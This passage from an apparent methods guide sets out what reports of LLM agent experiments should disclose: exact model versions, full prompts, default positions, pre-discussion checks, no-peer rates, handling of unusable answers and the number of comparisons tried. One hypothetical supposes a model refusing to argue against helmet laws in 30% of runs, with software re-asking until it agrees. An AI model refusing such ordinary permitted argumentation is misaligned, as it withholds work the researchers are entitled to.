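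- **Exact model versions**, with the provider, the dates of the runs, and the sampling and reasoning settings. A product name isn't enough. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* cites research showing that GPT-4's performance shifted substantially between its March and June 2023 versions. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) adds that temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers, so researchers should also archive the raw outputs.
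- **Full prompts**, word for word, including the layout of the persona and of the other agents' messages. Downes and colleagues cite an experiment in which presenting the same persona as prose, a list or a table changed the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points, though the same change made a difference of only about one point on another model.
- **Default positions** for every model and issue, with the wordings used and the share of neutral answers.
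- **Pre-discussion checks**, including how many agents failed to hold their assigned value and whether the analysis left them out.
- **No-peer rates** for each model and value, from conversations with the same wording and number of rounds as the discussion.
- **Results by model**, broken down by value and by minority or majority place, with the number of runs behind each rate.

Readers can miss an important instruction even when a paper states it. Downes and colleagues rebuilt a published game in which agents earn points for choosing the same letter. In the original prompt, the model was to answer as an outside observer. With that wording, agents settled on the letter they individually favoured in 35% of 20 runs, compared with 100% of 20 runs when the prompt addressed the model as a player. They used a different model from the original study, so the size of the change may differ with the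 original model.

The report should also say how the software handled unusable answers and how often they occurred. Suppose a model refuses to argue against helmet laws in 30% of runs, and the software keeps asking until it agrees. Those runs then count towards the survival rate as if the agent had held the position all along. In the rebuilt letter game, fewer than 1% of answers were unusable, so the rule for handling them hardly mattered.

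Readers need to know how many comparisons the researchers tried. If nothing in the experiment has an effect, 20 independent tests at the 5% level will produce at least one significant result 64% of the time. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends choosing a few main comparisons in advance and disclosing all the others, including prompts the researchers tried and abandoned.
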